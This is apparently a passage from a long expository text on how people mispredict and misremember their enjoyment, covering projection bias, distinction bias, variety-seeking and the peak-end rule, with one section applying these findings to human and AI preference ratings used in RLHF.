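The number *a* measures the bias. If *a* is 0, she predicts her future enjoyment correctly, and if *a* is 1, she predicts that she will enjoy it exactly as much as she would now. If *a* is between 0 and 1, she adjusts in the right direction but not far enough.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 8 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and that a is 0.5. She is hungry now and is choosing a snack for a time when she will be full. Her forecast is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, but she will get only 2. If she is full now and will be hungry later, her forecast is again 5, but the bar will be worth 8. In general,

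forecast − experience = a · [u(c, present state) − u(c, future state)]

so the error disappears if she makes the forecast in the state in which she will eat the snack.

Whether the error changes her choice depends on the alternative. If an apple is worth 4 to her whether or not she is hungry, the hungry shopper will choose the chocolate because she expects it to be worth 5, and later wish she had chosen the apple. If a were below 1/3, she would forecast less than 4 for the chocolate and choose the apple, even though she would still overestimate the chocolate.

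Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 office workers, shop staff and others in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. They could choose fruit or an unhealthy snack such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Half of each group would receive the snack after lunch and half late in the afternoon.

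| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% chose unhealthy | 44% chose unhealthy |
| Full when choosing | 56% chose unhealthy | 26% chose unhealthy |

People took their future hunger into account: expecting to be hungry raised the share of unhealthy choices by about 32 percentage points on average. But being hungry when they chose, a week earlier, raised it by about 20 points, when it should have made no difference. These figures give a rough estimate of a if we assume that the share of people choosing an unhealthy snack rises in proportion to the forecast. The effect of future hunger is then proportional to 1 − a and that of present hunger to a, so a/(1 − a) = 20/32, and a is a little under 0.4.

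That estimate is uncertain. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, Read and van Leeuwen used time of day as a proxy for hunger, and people may have confused hunger with tiredness at the end of the afternoon. The formula does fit another part of the result. It implies that present and future hunger have separate, additive effects, and the researchers found no sign of an interaction between them.

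Read and van Leeuwen also let everyone choose again when the snacks arrived. Among people who were full on both occasions, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70%. Present hunger can't explain this, because they had been just as full a week before. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the pull of immediate pleasure, and compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Smokers know how much they will want the next one. People may likewise have predicted correctly that they would want chocolate, and ordered an apple to stop themselves having it. A difference between an earlier and a later choice is therefore not always a forecasting error. The study also didn't measure how much people enjoyed eating what they chose.

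An experiment on pain that Loewenstein and Schkade describe had similar results. People could earn up to $5 by holding a hand in ice water for up to five minutes. Those who had never tried it were the most willing, those who had just tried it were the least willing, and those who had tried it a week earlier were in between. Yet all three groups gave much the same ratings of how painful it was. Evidently, people could say that ice water is very painful and still underestimate the pain when they decided whether to take the money.

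### Mugs and winter coats

Owning something can also change how much a person values it. People usually want more money to give up an object than they would have paid to get it, which is called the *endowment effect*. In *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people who did not yet own an object could foresee this. At Carnegie Mellon University, 14 students imagined owning a mug with the university's logo and predicted they would sell it for $3.73 on average. When the researchers gave them the mug minutes later, they wanted an average of $5.40 to sell it.

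Those students had no reason to predict carefully, so a second experiment gave participants an incentive. Executives attending classes at Northwestern University learned that a coin toss would decide whether they got a mug. Before the toss, they set the price at which they would sell the mug if they won it, knowing that the price would be binding. Their average price was $4.16, while executives who already had a mug wanted $5.96. Others, who were choosing between a mug and cash, valued the mug at $4.05.

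The formula for projection bias can use these figures directly, with ownership as the future state and the lack of a mug as the present one:

4.16 = (1 − a) × 5.96 + a × 4.05

This gives a = 0.94. Loewenstein and Adler did the same calculation and concluded that people had barely anticipated the effect of ownership. The winners of the toss then said what price they would have liked to set, which averaged $4.69. When the researchers used this instead of $5.96 as the true selling price, they still got a bias of 0.84.

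The bias is much greater than the one for snacks, perhaps because people understand hunger better than attachment. People are often full after lunch and hungry by five o'clock, but owners may not notice that they have become attached to an object until someone threatens to take it away. Loewenstein and Adler mention an unpublished experiment in which people who received an object became more reluctant to trade it but did not rank it any higher among other objects. So the executives may have misjudged how much they would dislike losing the mug rather than how much they would like having it. A mistake about enjoyment would matter more to someone deciding what to buy.

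In 2007 the economists Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang published evidence from a real market, catalogue orders for cold-weather items. A buyer who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will want it on milder days, which would make her more likely to return it than someone who ordered on a warmer day. The economists found that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30 degrees Fahrenheit lower, the probability of a return was about 4% higher in relative terms, so a return rate of 10% would become about 10.4%.

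The effect is small, but returning a coat takes effort, and a buyer who is only slightly disappointed will probably keep it. The study is useful because both judgements were real decisions with money at stake. Nobody had to answer a question about their feelings, so the study avoids the dispute over what people understand by happiness "in general". However, the reason for a return can't be inferred from the return itself, so the data cannot show what any particular buyer was thinking when she ordered.

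### What improves a forecast

If people overestimate the effect of an event because they forget what else will be happening in their lives, reminding them should reduce the error. Before making their forecasts, some of the football fans in Wilson and colleagues' experiments filled in a diary in advance for a day after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and seeing friends, and then wrote down what they expected to do in each hour. The exercise did not mention football, and the researchers presented it as part of a different study.

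Among the 27 Virginia fans, those who had filled in the diary expected to be only 0.08 points happier than usual on the day after a win. They were actually 0.54 points less happy than usual, so their forecasts were 0.62 points too high, compared with 1.57 points for the fans without a diary. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The diary group had also started out happier, at 7.46 on a nine-point scale against 6.71, which left them less room to predict an increase. In an earlier experiment with 88 fans, the diary also made forecasts for the following days more moderate and led people to expect to think about the game less.

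The diary makes forecasts more moderate, so it should help only when people overestimate how much their happiness will change. It would make forecasts less accurate for the health behaviours in Yang and colleagues' study, which made people feel better than they had predicted. It may also do little to help someone choose between options. If the diary moves her forecasts for three televisions towards her usual level of happiness by the same proportion, their order stays the same.

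Under the formula, a more direct remedy for projection bias may be to make the forecast in the state that will matter. For example, a person might choose next week's lunches after lunch, or try on a winter coat in mild weather. But a buyer can't put herself in the state of having owned a television for a month.

In 2009 Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and others tested whether a report from someone who had already had an experience could replace a forecast from imagination. Women at a university predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large as the first group's. A further experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation of them, gave a similar result.

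Most people thought the profile would be the better guide, perhaps because it was about the man, while the report seemed to be only about another woman. But the report came from someone who had been through the event, so it included things the forecaster would not have thought to imagine. The forecaster also did not have to guess at the effects of attention, excuses or hunger, since these had already affected the woman who gave the report.

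Using another person's rating as a forecast should fail when tastes differ widely. Suppose each person's rating of an experience is the sum of a quality that everyone appreciates equally and a personal taste that varies independently between people, with standard deviation t. The shared quality cancels out, so the forecast error is the difference between the two people's tastes, and the average squared error is 2t².

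The average squared error of her own forecast is its bias squared plus the variance of its errors. If she overestimates by 2 points on average, and her errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the total is 4 + 1 = 5. The other person's report has an average squared error of 2t², so it is more accurate than her forecast if t is below about 1.6 points. If t is 2, the report's average squared error is 8, and her own forecast is more accurate.

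Averaging ratings from more people reduces the expected squared error, which is t²(1 + 1/n) for n people. If t is 2, the average of ten ratings has an error of 4.4, slightly lower than that of her own forecast. No matter how many people's ratings are averaged, the error can't fall below t², which is 4 here, because the ratings contain no information about how her taste differs from the average.

A report can also help her to rank several options. In the same model, the correlation between two people's ratings across options equals the share of the variation that comes from the shared quality. If half the variation comes from that quality, the correlation is 0.5, about the same as the correlation between people's forecast and actual reactions to unpleasant events in Moeck and colleagues' second study. One stranger's opinion is therefore a better guide than such forecasts only if most of the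 variation comes from things that everyone likes or dislikes. For example, a reviewer's complaint that a television's menus freeze should be useful to almost any buyer, but he may find the picture too bright only because he watches in the dark.

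## Comparing options before use and living with one afterwards

Someone who reviews a television after using it at home has usually lived with just that one. In the shop, a buyer can compare three sets and see that one has a sharper picture, another has a thinner frame and the third costs $200 less. If she pays extra for the sharper picture, she won't have a duller one beside it at home for comparison.

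Comparing options before buying can mislead a buyer even if she takes the rest of her life into account and is in the right mood when she chooses. In the shop she judges which set is better, but at home she considers only whether the one she bought is good, if she thinks about it at all.

### Side by side and one at a time

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, call judging options side by side *joint evaluation* and judging one option alone *separate evaluation*. When people compare a 4,000-square-foot house with a 3,000-square-foot one, the extra space seems worth having. Someone who sees only the smaller house has no precise idea how good 3,000 square feet is. Hsee and Zhang think people in this position judge the option as roughly good or bad, depending on whether it is above or below some reference point, and are fairly insensitive to differences between options on the same side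 of that point.

People tend to compare options side by side when they choose (joint evaluation) but experience only one of them afterwards (separate evaluation). If so, people choosing between a good option and a slightly better one would overestimate how much the difference will matter to them, which Hsee and Zhang call the *distinction bias*. They would not overestimate how much the difference between a bad option and a good one will matter, because people feel that difference even when they see only one of the two.

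To test this, they asked 249 students to imagine having written a book of poems and tried to sell it on campus. One group compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them. Each of the other students considered a single figure. The table gives average happiness on a nine-point scale.

| Copies sold | Comparing all four figures | Considering only this figure |
|---|---|---|
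| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures expected to be 5.2 points happier selling 240 copies than 80. The difference was 0.7 points among students who each saw only one figure. Selling 80 copies seemed disappointing next to selling 240, but pleasant when considered alone. The comparison also made students underestimate how much better selling 80 copies would be than selling none.

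Nobody in this study had sold a poem, so both groups were rating imagined outcomes. The difference between their ratings may also partly reflect how people use rating scales. A student rating four sales figures on one scale will naturally spread them out, while a student rating only one has no reason to save the top of the scale for a better figure.

A second study compared predictions with real experiences. Some students compared four word lists, with 10 or 25 positive words such as "love" or 10 or 25 negative words such as "hatred", and predicted how reading each would make them feel. They expected 25 positive words to make them happier than 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Students who actually read one of the lists reported 6.27 after 25 positive words and 6.69 after 10, which was not a significant difference. Other students predicted their reaction to a single list, and their predictions resembled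 the readers' reports. This suggests that the error came from comparing the lists rather than from a lack of experience with them.

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated both studies online with 824 people. They replicated the result of the poem study but not that of the word study, in which people who compared the tasks did not consistently overpredict the effect of a longer list. The distinction bias therefore has firmer support for imagined outcomes than for experienced ones, although the word lists may be too dull for us to learn much about televisions from them.

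In their most elaborate experiment, Hsee and Zhang offered Chinese students two packages: recalling a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some students chose for other people, knowing that those people would never hear of the alternative. They also predicted how the others would feel about each task and each chocolate. The table compares these predictions with the reports of students who received one package without choosing it. Both are on a scale from −4 to +4.

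| | Predicted for others | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 |
| Recalling a success | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| Large chocolate | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Small chocolate | 0.47 | 1.94 |

Of the choosers, 65% chose recalling a failure and getting a large chocolate over recalling a success and getting a small one. But students given the first package rated the whole experience at −0.71, while those given the second rated it at 2.41. The large chocolate brought no more pleasure than the small one, and recalling a failure was worse than the choosers expected. Students choosing for themselves chose the large chocolate just as often, and those who did were also less happy than those who did not.

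Overestimating the chocolate does not fully explain the choice. The choosers' own predictions add up to 2.09 for the failure package and 2.60 for the success package, so they should have preferred the success package. People may not simply add the parts of an experience together. Hsee and Zhang also describe a tendency to favour whatever seems more rational, such as a larger quantity, over what one expects to enjoy, and some choosers may have taken the larger chocolate for that reason. However, two-thirds of another 33 students predicted that the failure package would make people happier overall, which is evidence against that explanation.

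The bias should be weakest when people know a scale well. In a version of the poem study that used a professor's grades instead of sales, students gave similar answers whether they saw one grade or all four. They knew how they felt about a B without seeing it beside an A. An engineer who has spent years testing televisions may likewise know what a given resolution looks like without comparing it to another.

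Hsee and Zhang recommend that everyone else choose a product the way they will later use it. They describe a man who compared two pairs of speakers in a soundproof room, bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better, and later banished it to the basement. They think he would have done better to hear one pair, write down his impression, have a cup of tea, and then hear the other pair in a different room. But they would advise a woman to compare dresses directly if she is going to a party where everyone will be comparing them. They also recommend comparison when enjoyment isn't the aim, as when a college wants the applicants with the most academic potential.

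### Crisps beside chocolate

In separate evaluation, people usually can't see the alternative. Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Consuming experience*, asked whether people would compare an experience with an alternative even when the alternative was in front of them. They suspected that comparing takes attention, and that having an experience uses more attention than forecasting it.

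In one experiment, 45 Harvard students sat in front of a portion of crisps. In the corner of the room were either chocolate bars or less appealing foods such as sardines, Spam and tinned haggis, which the experimenter never mentioned. Students who only imagined eating the crisps marked their expected enjoyment at an average of 56 on a 143-millimetre line with the chocolate in the room and 90 with the less appealing foods. Those who ate the crisps averaged 82 and 72 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because nobody had rated the other foods, it is harder to explain this result by people spreading their ratings across a scale.

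Another experiment varied how much attention eating required. At their own pace, people had eaten about one crisp every 15 seconds. Morewedge and colleagues rang a bell to make some of the 98 students eat, or imagine eating, at that pace, and others at one crisp every 45 seconds. This time the chocolate or sardines were on the table.

| | With chocolate | With sardines |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, normal pace | 72 | 109 |
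| Ate, normal pace | 100 | 89 |
| Imagined, slow pace | 79 | 105 |
| Ate, slow pace | 75 | 108 |

At the slow pace, the forecasts were almost exactly right. People with 45 seconds between crisps evidently had time to look at the chocolate and feel deprived. Eaters also made comparisons when it was easy to do so. In a further experiment, they enjoyed a brand of crisps more after a worse brand than after a better one. The forecasters had not expected this, so forecasters can also underestimate the effect of a comparison.

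These experiments were small. The one with the bell had about 12 people in each group. In all five experiments that Morewedge and colleagues report, the key test was only just significant, with p-values between 0.026 and 0.05. A real effect would usually produce a wider spread, including some much smaller p-values and perhaps a non-significant result, so the true effect may be weaker than these averages suggest. Morewedge and colleagues warn that eating may absorb people more than owning a house or earning a salary does. A television might be somewhere in between. A buyer gripped by a film is unlikely to think about the set she didn't buy, but she may think about it while waiting for a slow menu to load.

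### Features that buyers want and users do not

The best-known consumer research on this question is about *feature fatigue*, which Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust described in 2005. People choose a product because it can do many things and then find it tiresome to use. According to CBS News, each of their three studies asked between 130 and 190 undergraduates to judge digital video and audio players with different numbers of features. In one comparison, mentioned in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, people tended to prefer a video player with 21 features to one with seven.

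According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2006), 66% of students preferred the model with the most features before using it. After use, that share fell to 44%, and 56% preferred a simpler model.

The students expected the more complicated players to be harder to use, and many wanted them anyway. A later study of 1,300 people, described in McCombs School of Business' *Marketers Can Manage ‘Feature Creep’*, also found that extra features made people expect a product to be more capable and harder to use. Thompson and colleagues concluded that the weight people gave to capability and ease of use changed with use.

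A preference can reverse when a person changes how much weight she gives each quality, even if all her beliefs were correct. Suppose a player with seven features scores 4 for capability and 7 for ease of use, while one with 21 features scores 7 and 3. A shopper who gives capability three-quarters of the weight will value them at 4.75 and 6, and choose the one with 21 features. If a week of use leads her to weight the two qualities equally, the values become 5.5 and 5, and she will wish she had bought the simpler player even though she has learned nothing new about either.

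Joint evaluation doesn't explain this reversal very well, because the students were choosing between models on both occasions. It seems more likely that a list of features makes a product's capability easy to picture, but people don't take seriously how hard it is to use until they have used it. Rust advised trying a product, and comparing several, before buying. That is compatible with Hsee and Zhang's advice if the buyer tries them one at a time.

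### Planning too much variety

People also compare options when they choose several things at once for later use. In 1990 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson asked students to choose snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day.

Read and Loewenstein (*Diversification Bias*, 1995) repeated this with 378 students who received snacks in three weekly classes, and found a similar gap (45% against 8%). They then looked for a sensible reason for it. Letting people taste every snack first, in case they chose variety because they were unsure what they liked, made no difference. Reminding people who chose week by week what they had eaten before, in case they had forgotten, did not make them choose significantly more variety.

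When the later snacks arrived, the researchers asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer something else. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those changes were towards less variety. Random changes would have tended to increase variety, since there were six snacks to choose from. Students could not have the snack they now preferred, so they had little to gain from admitting a mistake.

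Read and Loewenstein suggest two causes, one of which is that people choosing in advance treat the week between snacks as if it were a few minutes. A second chocolate bar is unappealing straight after the first, but not seven days later. This would explain why about 65% of students who chose two of one snack and one of another in advance put the odd one in the middle, as if they needed a rest from their favourite. The figure was 28% among those who chose week by week.

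The other cause is the way choices are grouped. On Halloween, Read and Loewenstein offered children two kinds of chocolate bar at two neighbouring houses. All 13 children who took two bars at one house chose one of each kind. Of 25 children who took one bar at each house, less than a minute apart, only 12 ended up with one of each. Satiation can't explain the difference, because every child left with two uneaten bars. A child holding two bars can see that they match, and so can a shopper with a week's yoghurt in her basket, but she will eat the yoghurts one at a time.

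People can want a different snack without enjoying the planned one less. In *Which Is Better*, Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001) measured enjoyment directly. They found that people liked sets of audio tracks with little variety most, but were more likely to pick varied sets when they chose everything at once. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) show that this depends on timing. They had 70 students choose ten pieces of classical music from a library of nine, either all in advance or one at a time.

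| | Different pieces chosen | Enjoyment (−4 to +4) |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks, chosen in advance | 7.22 | 1.83 |
| No breaks, chosen one at a time | 7.61 | 1.66 |
| Two-minute breaks, chosen in advance | 7.25 | 0.06 |
| Two-minute breaks, chosen one at a time | 5.77 | 1.71 |

Students who chose in advance picked about seven different pieces of music whether or not there would be breaks. That number suited them when the music was continuous. When there were breaks, they would have wanted fewer pieces, and they enjoyed their selection much less than students who chose as they went.

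This is a large drop in enjoyment for one or two extra pieces of music, and another experiment by Galak and colleagues raises the same doubt about the size of the effect. People who heard a mixture of their three favourite songs rated the experience 7.44 out of 9 when the songs played without a break and 4.33 when there was a minute between them. Underestimating the gap may explain why people choose too much variety, but it doesn't explain why a minute's pause should make a varied playlist so much less enjoyable.

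### Interest in a product and repeat purchase

Companies that sell shampoo or breakfast cereal need to know both whether people want to try a product and whether they will buy it again, and their researchers usually measure the two separately. In a *concept test*, researchers show people a description of a new product, often with a price, and ask whether they would buy it. This measures interest before use, much as a click on an article measures interest in it rather than satisfaction with it. To learn about repeat purchase, researchers need people who have used the product at home.

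The market researchers J. H. Parfitt and B. J. K. Collins set out the usual arithmetic in 1968. For a product whose buyers purchase about as much as other people in the market,

long-run market share = share of buyers who ever try it × share of their later purchases that go to it

Suppose 40% of buyers try a cereal because of its charming box, but it makes up only 10% of their later purchases. Its eventual share is 4%. If 15% of buyers try a plain cereal and it makes up 40% of their later purchases, its eventual share is 6%. A company that relied on the concept test would wrongly launch the first cereal, and sales in the first few weeks would seem to confirm the decision.

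Models for forecasting sales before a launch follow the same division. In Assessor, which Alvin Silk and Glen Urban described in 1978, shoppers see advertisements and can buy the new product in a mock shop. Researchers later ask the people who took it home whether they would buy it again. Neither measurement can replace the other, because a product that nobody tries gets no repeat purchases, however good it is. Repeat purchases also come only from people interested enough to try the product, so they don't show what everyone else would have thought of it.

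### Ideal partners and real ones

A shopper who lists her requirements in advance relies on them to predict how she will react to a real product. Psychologists have tested this kind of prediction most thoroughly with romantic partners, because people readily list what they want in a partner and later meet actual candidates.

*A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching* (Eastwick et al., 2025) used data from 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner, and the researchers tested whether participants thought more highly of current or potential partners who matched these ideals better. They did, but the relationship was modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.19. If we treat this as a correlation and use the conversion for pairs given earlier, then of two people, the one whose partner matches her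 ideals better will also think more highly of her partner about 56% of the time.

Even this association arises partly because nearly everyone wants a kind, intelligent partner and is happier with one. Allowing for these shared preferences reduced the coefficient to 0.11. The coefficient for individual traits averaged 0.04. For ambition, for example, it measures how much more someone who especially values ambition likes an ambitious partner. The results were similar for people who had stated their ideals before the relationship began.

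Stated preferences may predict even less well at the start of a relationship. In 2017 Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel used two speed-dating studies to train a machine-learning model to predict desire. Single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences, then had a four-minute date with each person of the opposite sex at the event. The model used their answers to predict desire, which the researchers divided into three parts to see which it could predict: how much a person tends to like everyone, how much everyone tends to like that person, and how much one person likes another beyond what these two tendencies would suggest.

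The model predicted between 4% and 18% of the variation in how much people liked others in general, and between 7% and 27% of the variation in how much others liked them. It could not predict any of the attraction specific to a particular pair. A dating service could use such a model to find popular clients, but not to tell a client which of two equally popular people she would prefer.

Participants met for only four minutes, and a model trained on a few hundred people could miss a complicated pattern. These studies are also a hard test for stated preferences, because a partner is harder to describe in a list than a television. A buyer's insistence on 8K will predict her satisfaction very well if she needs it to connect a particular camera, but less well if she is using it as a proxy for a picture she will love.

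### Two AI answers in training and one in use

Contractors who compare answers for RLHF evaluate them jointly, while a user normally sees one answer and evaluates it separately. The distinction bias could therefore affect a reward model too. If one answer compares eight televisions and the other compares six, or if one has a slightly warmer greeting, a rater who sees both may choose on that basis, and training will then favour longer lists and warmer greetings. A user who sees only the answer with six televisions won't miss the other two.

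This is an inference from experiments with imaginary poems and real chocolate, and no one has tested it on AI answers. To test it directly, researchers could ask some people to choose between pairs of answers and give others one answer each to use. They could then check whether the differences that decided the comparisons affected how well the advice worked or how satisfied its users were.

Existing studies show that the way researchers ask for a judgement of AI answers changes the result. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of individual answers and direct comparisons of the same answers. The preferences implied by the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. Some of this disagreement may be due to the coarse rating scale, because two answers can receive the same rating even if a judge prefers one when comparing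 them. But people also seemed to attend to different qualities. They gave denser answers higher ratings, but favoured accuracy when they compared answers directly.

Comparison can also make some qualities easier to judge. Hsee and Zhang describe an earlier experiment with two applicants for a programming job, one with more programming experience and the other with better grades. People who saw both would pay the experienced applicant more. Among people who saw only one, those who saw the applicant with better grades would pay more, because experience was hard to judge alone. Accuracy may also be easier to judge by comparison. If one answer falsely says that a television has 8K and another says that it doesn't, a rater at least knows that there is something to check. A user who sees only the false answer doesn't know to check it, and will like it until the television arrives without 8K.

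Comparison has the opposite effect in some tests with AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) edited worse answers to include superficial features that an AI judge was known to favour. This reversed about 35% of the judge's direct comparisons, but only about 9% of the preferences implied by its separate scores. Judging answers one at a time can therefore sometimes protect against superficial differences. The result can't confirm Hsee and Zhang's explanation, though, because an AI judge doesn't live with its choice afterwards.

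Nobody in these studies had to live with an answer, so the studies can show that ratings and comparisons disagree, but not which is closer to the judgement of someone who has followed the advice. Rating a single answer resembles use in that the rater sees what a user would see, but the rating is still immediate. The television buyer who pressed thumbs-up had read only one answer, yet she was wrong about 8K.

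Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, identify a different problem, which would remain even if raters knew exactly how useful every answer would be. A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. Their proof includes a small example, which the table below adapts to television buyers. Three customers ask the same question but need different things, and the assistant can't tell them apart, so it must use one approach for all of them. The numbers show how useful each approach would be.

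| | Recommend set X | Recommend set Y | Ask a question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Customer 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Customer 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Asking a question first is the most useful approach overall, but it isn't the best for any one customer. For two of the three customers, recommending set X is better than either asking or recommending set Y. Zhao and colleagues explain that standard RLHF amounts to an election by Borda count, in which each customer gives two points to her favourite approach and one to her second choice. Set X gets four points, the question gets three and set Y gets two. Training would therefore teach the assistant to recommend set X without asking, which is slightly better for two customers and useless for the third.

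Their general theorem covers any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons. It assumes that training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, some set of usefulness values will make the trained model much less useful than the best available model. The ratio of the best model's usefulness to the trained model's grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of approaches the model can choose from. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much usefulness a typical chatbot loses. Zhao and colleagues think the loss mainly affects cautious approaches that work tolerably well everywhere, such as rechecking a step of reasoning, because a cleaner answer wins the comparison whenever the check was unnecessary.

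Real raters disagree and make errors, and under the Bradley-Terry model, how often they choose one option over another carries some information about the size of the difference between the two. Zhao and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind remains even when choices follow that model with linear scores.

They conclude that tasks such as planning a trip need human scores as well as comparisons. In the table above, adding up the scores would show that asking a question was best. However, the poem study suggests that people who judge one thing at a time may not give such informative scores. Students who imagined selling 80 copies were nearly as happy as those who imagined selling 240, and a rater who sees only one decent answer may be equally vague about how good it is. Raters might do better on a scale they know well, as the students did with grades. For advice about televisions, that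 could mean asking raters whether the recommended set meets each of the customer's requirements, or how many hours of searching the answer would save her.

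## Why judgements made afterwards can also mislead

When the shop asks the buyer to review her television a month after it arrives, she no longer has to imagine owning it, but she has to sum up about thirty evenings from memory in a few stars. Her review is an estimate of how the month went. Like her forecast, it contains some random errors and some in a predictable direction.

### The worst moment and the last

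To study these errors, researchers need a record of the experience as it happened. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people moved a sliding knob to show how they felt while watching 16 short film clips, half pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation). Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes, and each person saw half the clips in the short version and half in the long one. Afterwards they rated the overall pleasure or discomfort each clip had given them.

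The average of the most intense moment and the last moment predicted these ratings well, with a correlation of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. This pattern is called the *peak-end rule*. After the researchers controlled for this average, the length of a clip had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones), which is known as *duration neglect*.

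Perhaps people thought the question was about how intense their feelings had been. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore asked people to help compile a videotape that would cause future viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. The length of the clips made no difference to how people ranked them, even though two minutes of an amputation is worse for the viewer than 45 seconds.

The same thing happened in a Toronto hospital with patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain. The procedures varied widely in length, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13 minutes. The later rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. The doctors' views on whether a patient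 should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

A larger study tested the rule in a randomised experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but many patients found it less painful than the moments just before it. These patients rated the whole procedure better than the others did, even though the extra minute had only added discomfort.

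### Choosing the longer ordeal

A distorted memory matters more if people act on it. In a 1993 experiment, people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds in one trial and the other hand in water for 90 seconds in another. The first 60 seconds of both trials were the same, but over the last 30 seconds of the long trial the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the participants did the short trial first and half did the long one first. Later, the experimenter had them choose which trial to repeat.

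Of the 32 participants, 69% chose the long trial. In their moment-to-moment ratings, 21 of the 32 had recorded their pain as falling while the water warmed. Among these 21, pain averaged 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 14. The table shows what this implies if we assume for simplicity that their pain stayed at 8.5 for the whole first minute and then fell steadily.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
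|---|---|---|
| Total pain (rating × seconds) | 510 | about 704 |
| Average of peak and end | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Average over the whole trial | 8.5 | about 7.8 |

The long trial involved almost 40% more pain in total, but 17 of these 21 people chose to repeat it. The other 11 participants had felt no clear improvement as the water warmed, so their peak-end average was about the same for both trials, and only five of them chose the long one. In a replication with 37 new people, who were not asked to report their pain during the trials, 65% chose the long trial.

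Most participants correctly recalled which trial had lasted longer, but they chose to repeat the one they remembered disliking less. In unpublished experiments, Kahneman and colleagues asked people to choose between descriptions of a long and a short trial, and almost everyone chose the short one. But people who judged such descriptions one by one mostly followed the peak-end rule. In Hsee and Zhang's experiments, comparing options side by side made people care too much about small differences. With the cold water, a side-by-side comparison would have drawn attention to the difference in duration, which mattered.

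### Adding up the moments

To call the choice of the long trial a mistake, we need a standard for how good or bad an experience was as a whole. Kahneman and colleagues call this *total utility* and propose three axioms for deriving it from a complete record of instant utility:

1. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, does not change total utility.
2. Making any moment better never lowers total utility.
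3. If an experience consists of two parts, replacing one part with something of higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

They prove that all three hold if and only if total utility ranks experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and equals 0 for a neutral moment. In other words, we convert the rating of each moment into a value and add up the values over time. The conversion is there because a pain rated 8 may not be exactly twice as bad as one rated 4. Because the values are simply added up, their order doesn't matter, and a terrible last minute counts no more than a terrible first one.

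The people who preferred the long trial violated the first two axioms taken together. Suppose we add 30 neutral seconds to the end of the short trial. By the first axiom, its total utility stays the same. Replacing those neutral seconds with 30 seconds in cold water makes each of those moments worse, so by the second axiom it can't raise total utility. The result is the long trial, so the long trial can't be better than the short one. The experiment doesn't show which of the two axioms people would give up. The axioms allow indifference between the trials, but indifferent people would have split about evenly.

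This reasoning treats the cold water as a self-contained episode, but real episodes are rarely self-contained. Patients may dread a colonoscopy beforehand and talk about it afterwards, and both are experiences too. The extra minute was meant to improve patients' memory of the examination so that they would be more willing to return. If it also made them less afraid of the next one, it could have raised their total utility over several years. Kahneman and colleagues partly allow for this, because they count a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and stories as a single outcome. But once later effects are included, there is often no obvious place to stop short of the person's whole life. The record of each moment may also be incomplete, since a patient who reports only her pain may be frightened or curious as well.

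The objection is weak for the cold-water trials, which probably changed nothing else in anyone's life, so choosing the long trial still looks like an error if the aim was to suffer less. It is stronger for a television, which may change how its owner spends her evenings and whom she invites round.

### From a minute to a month

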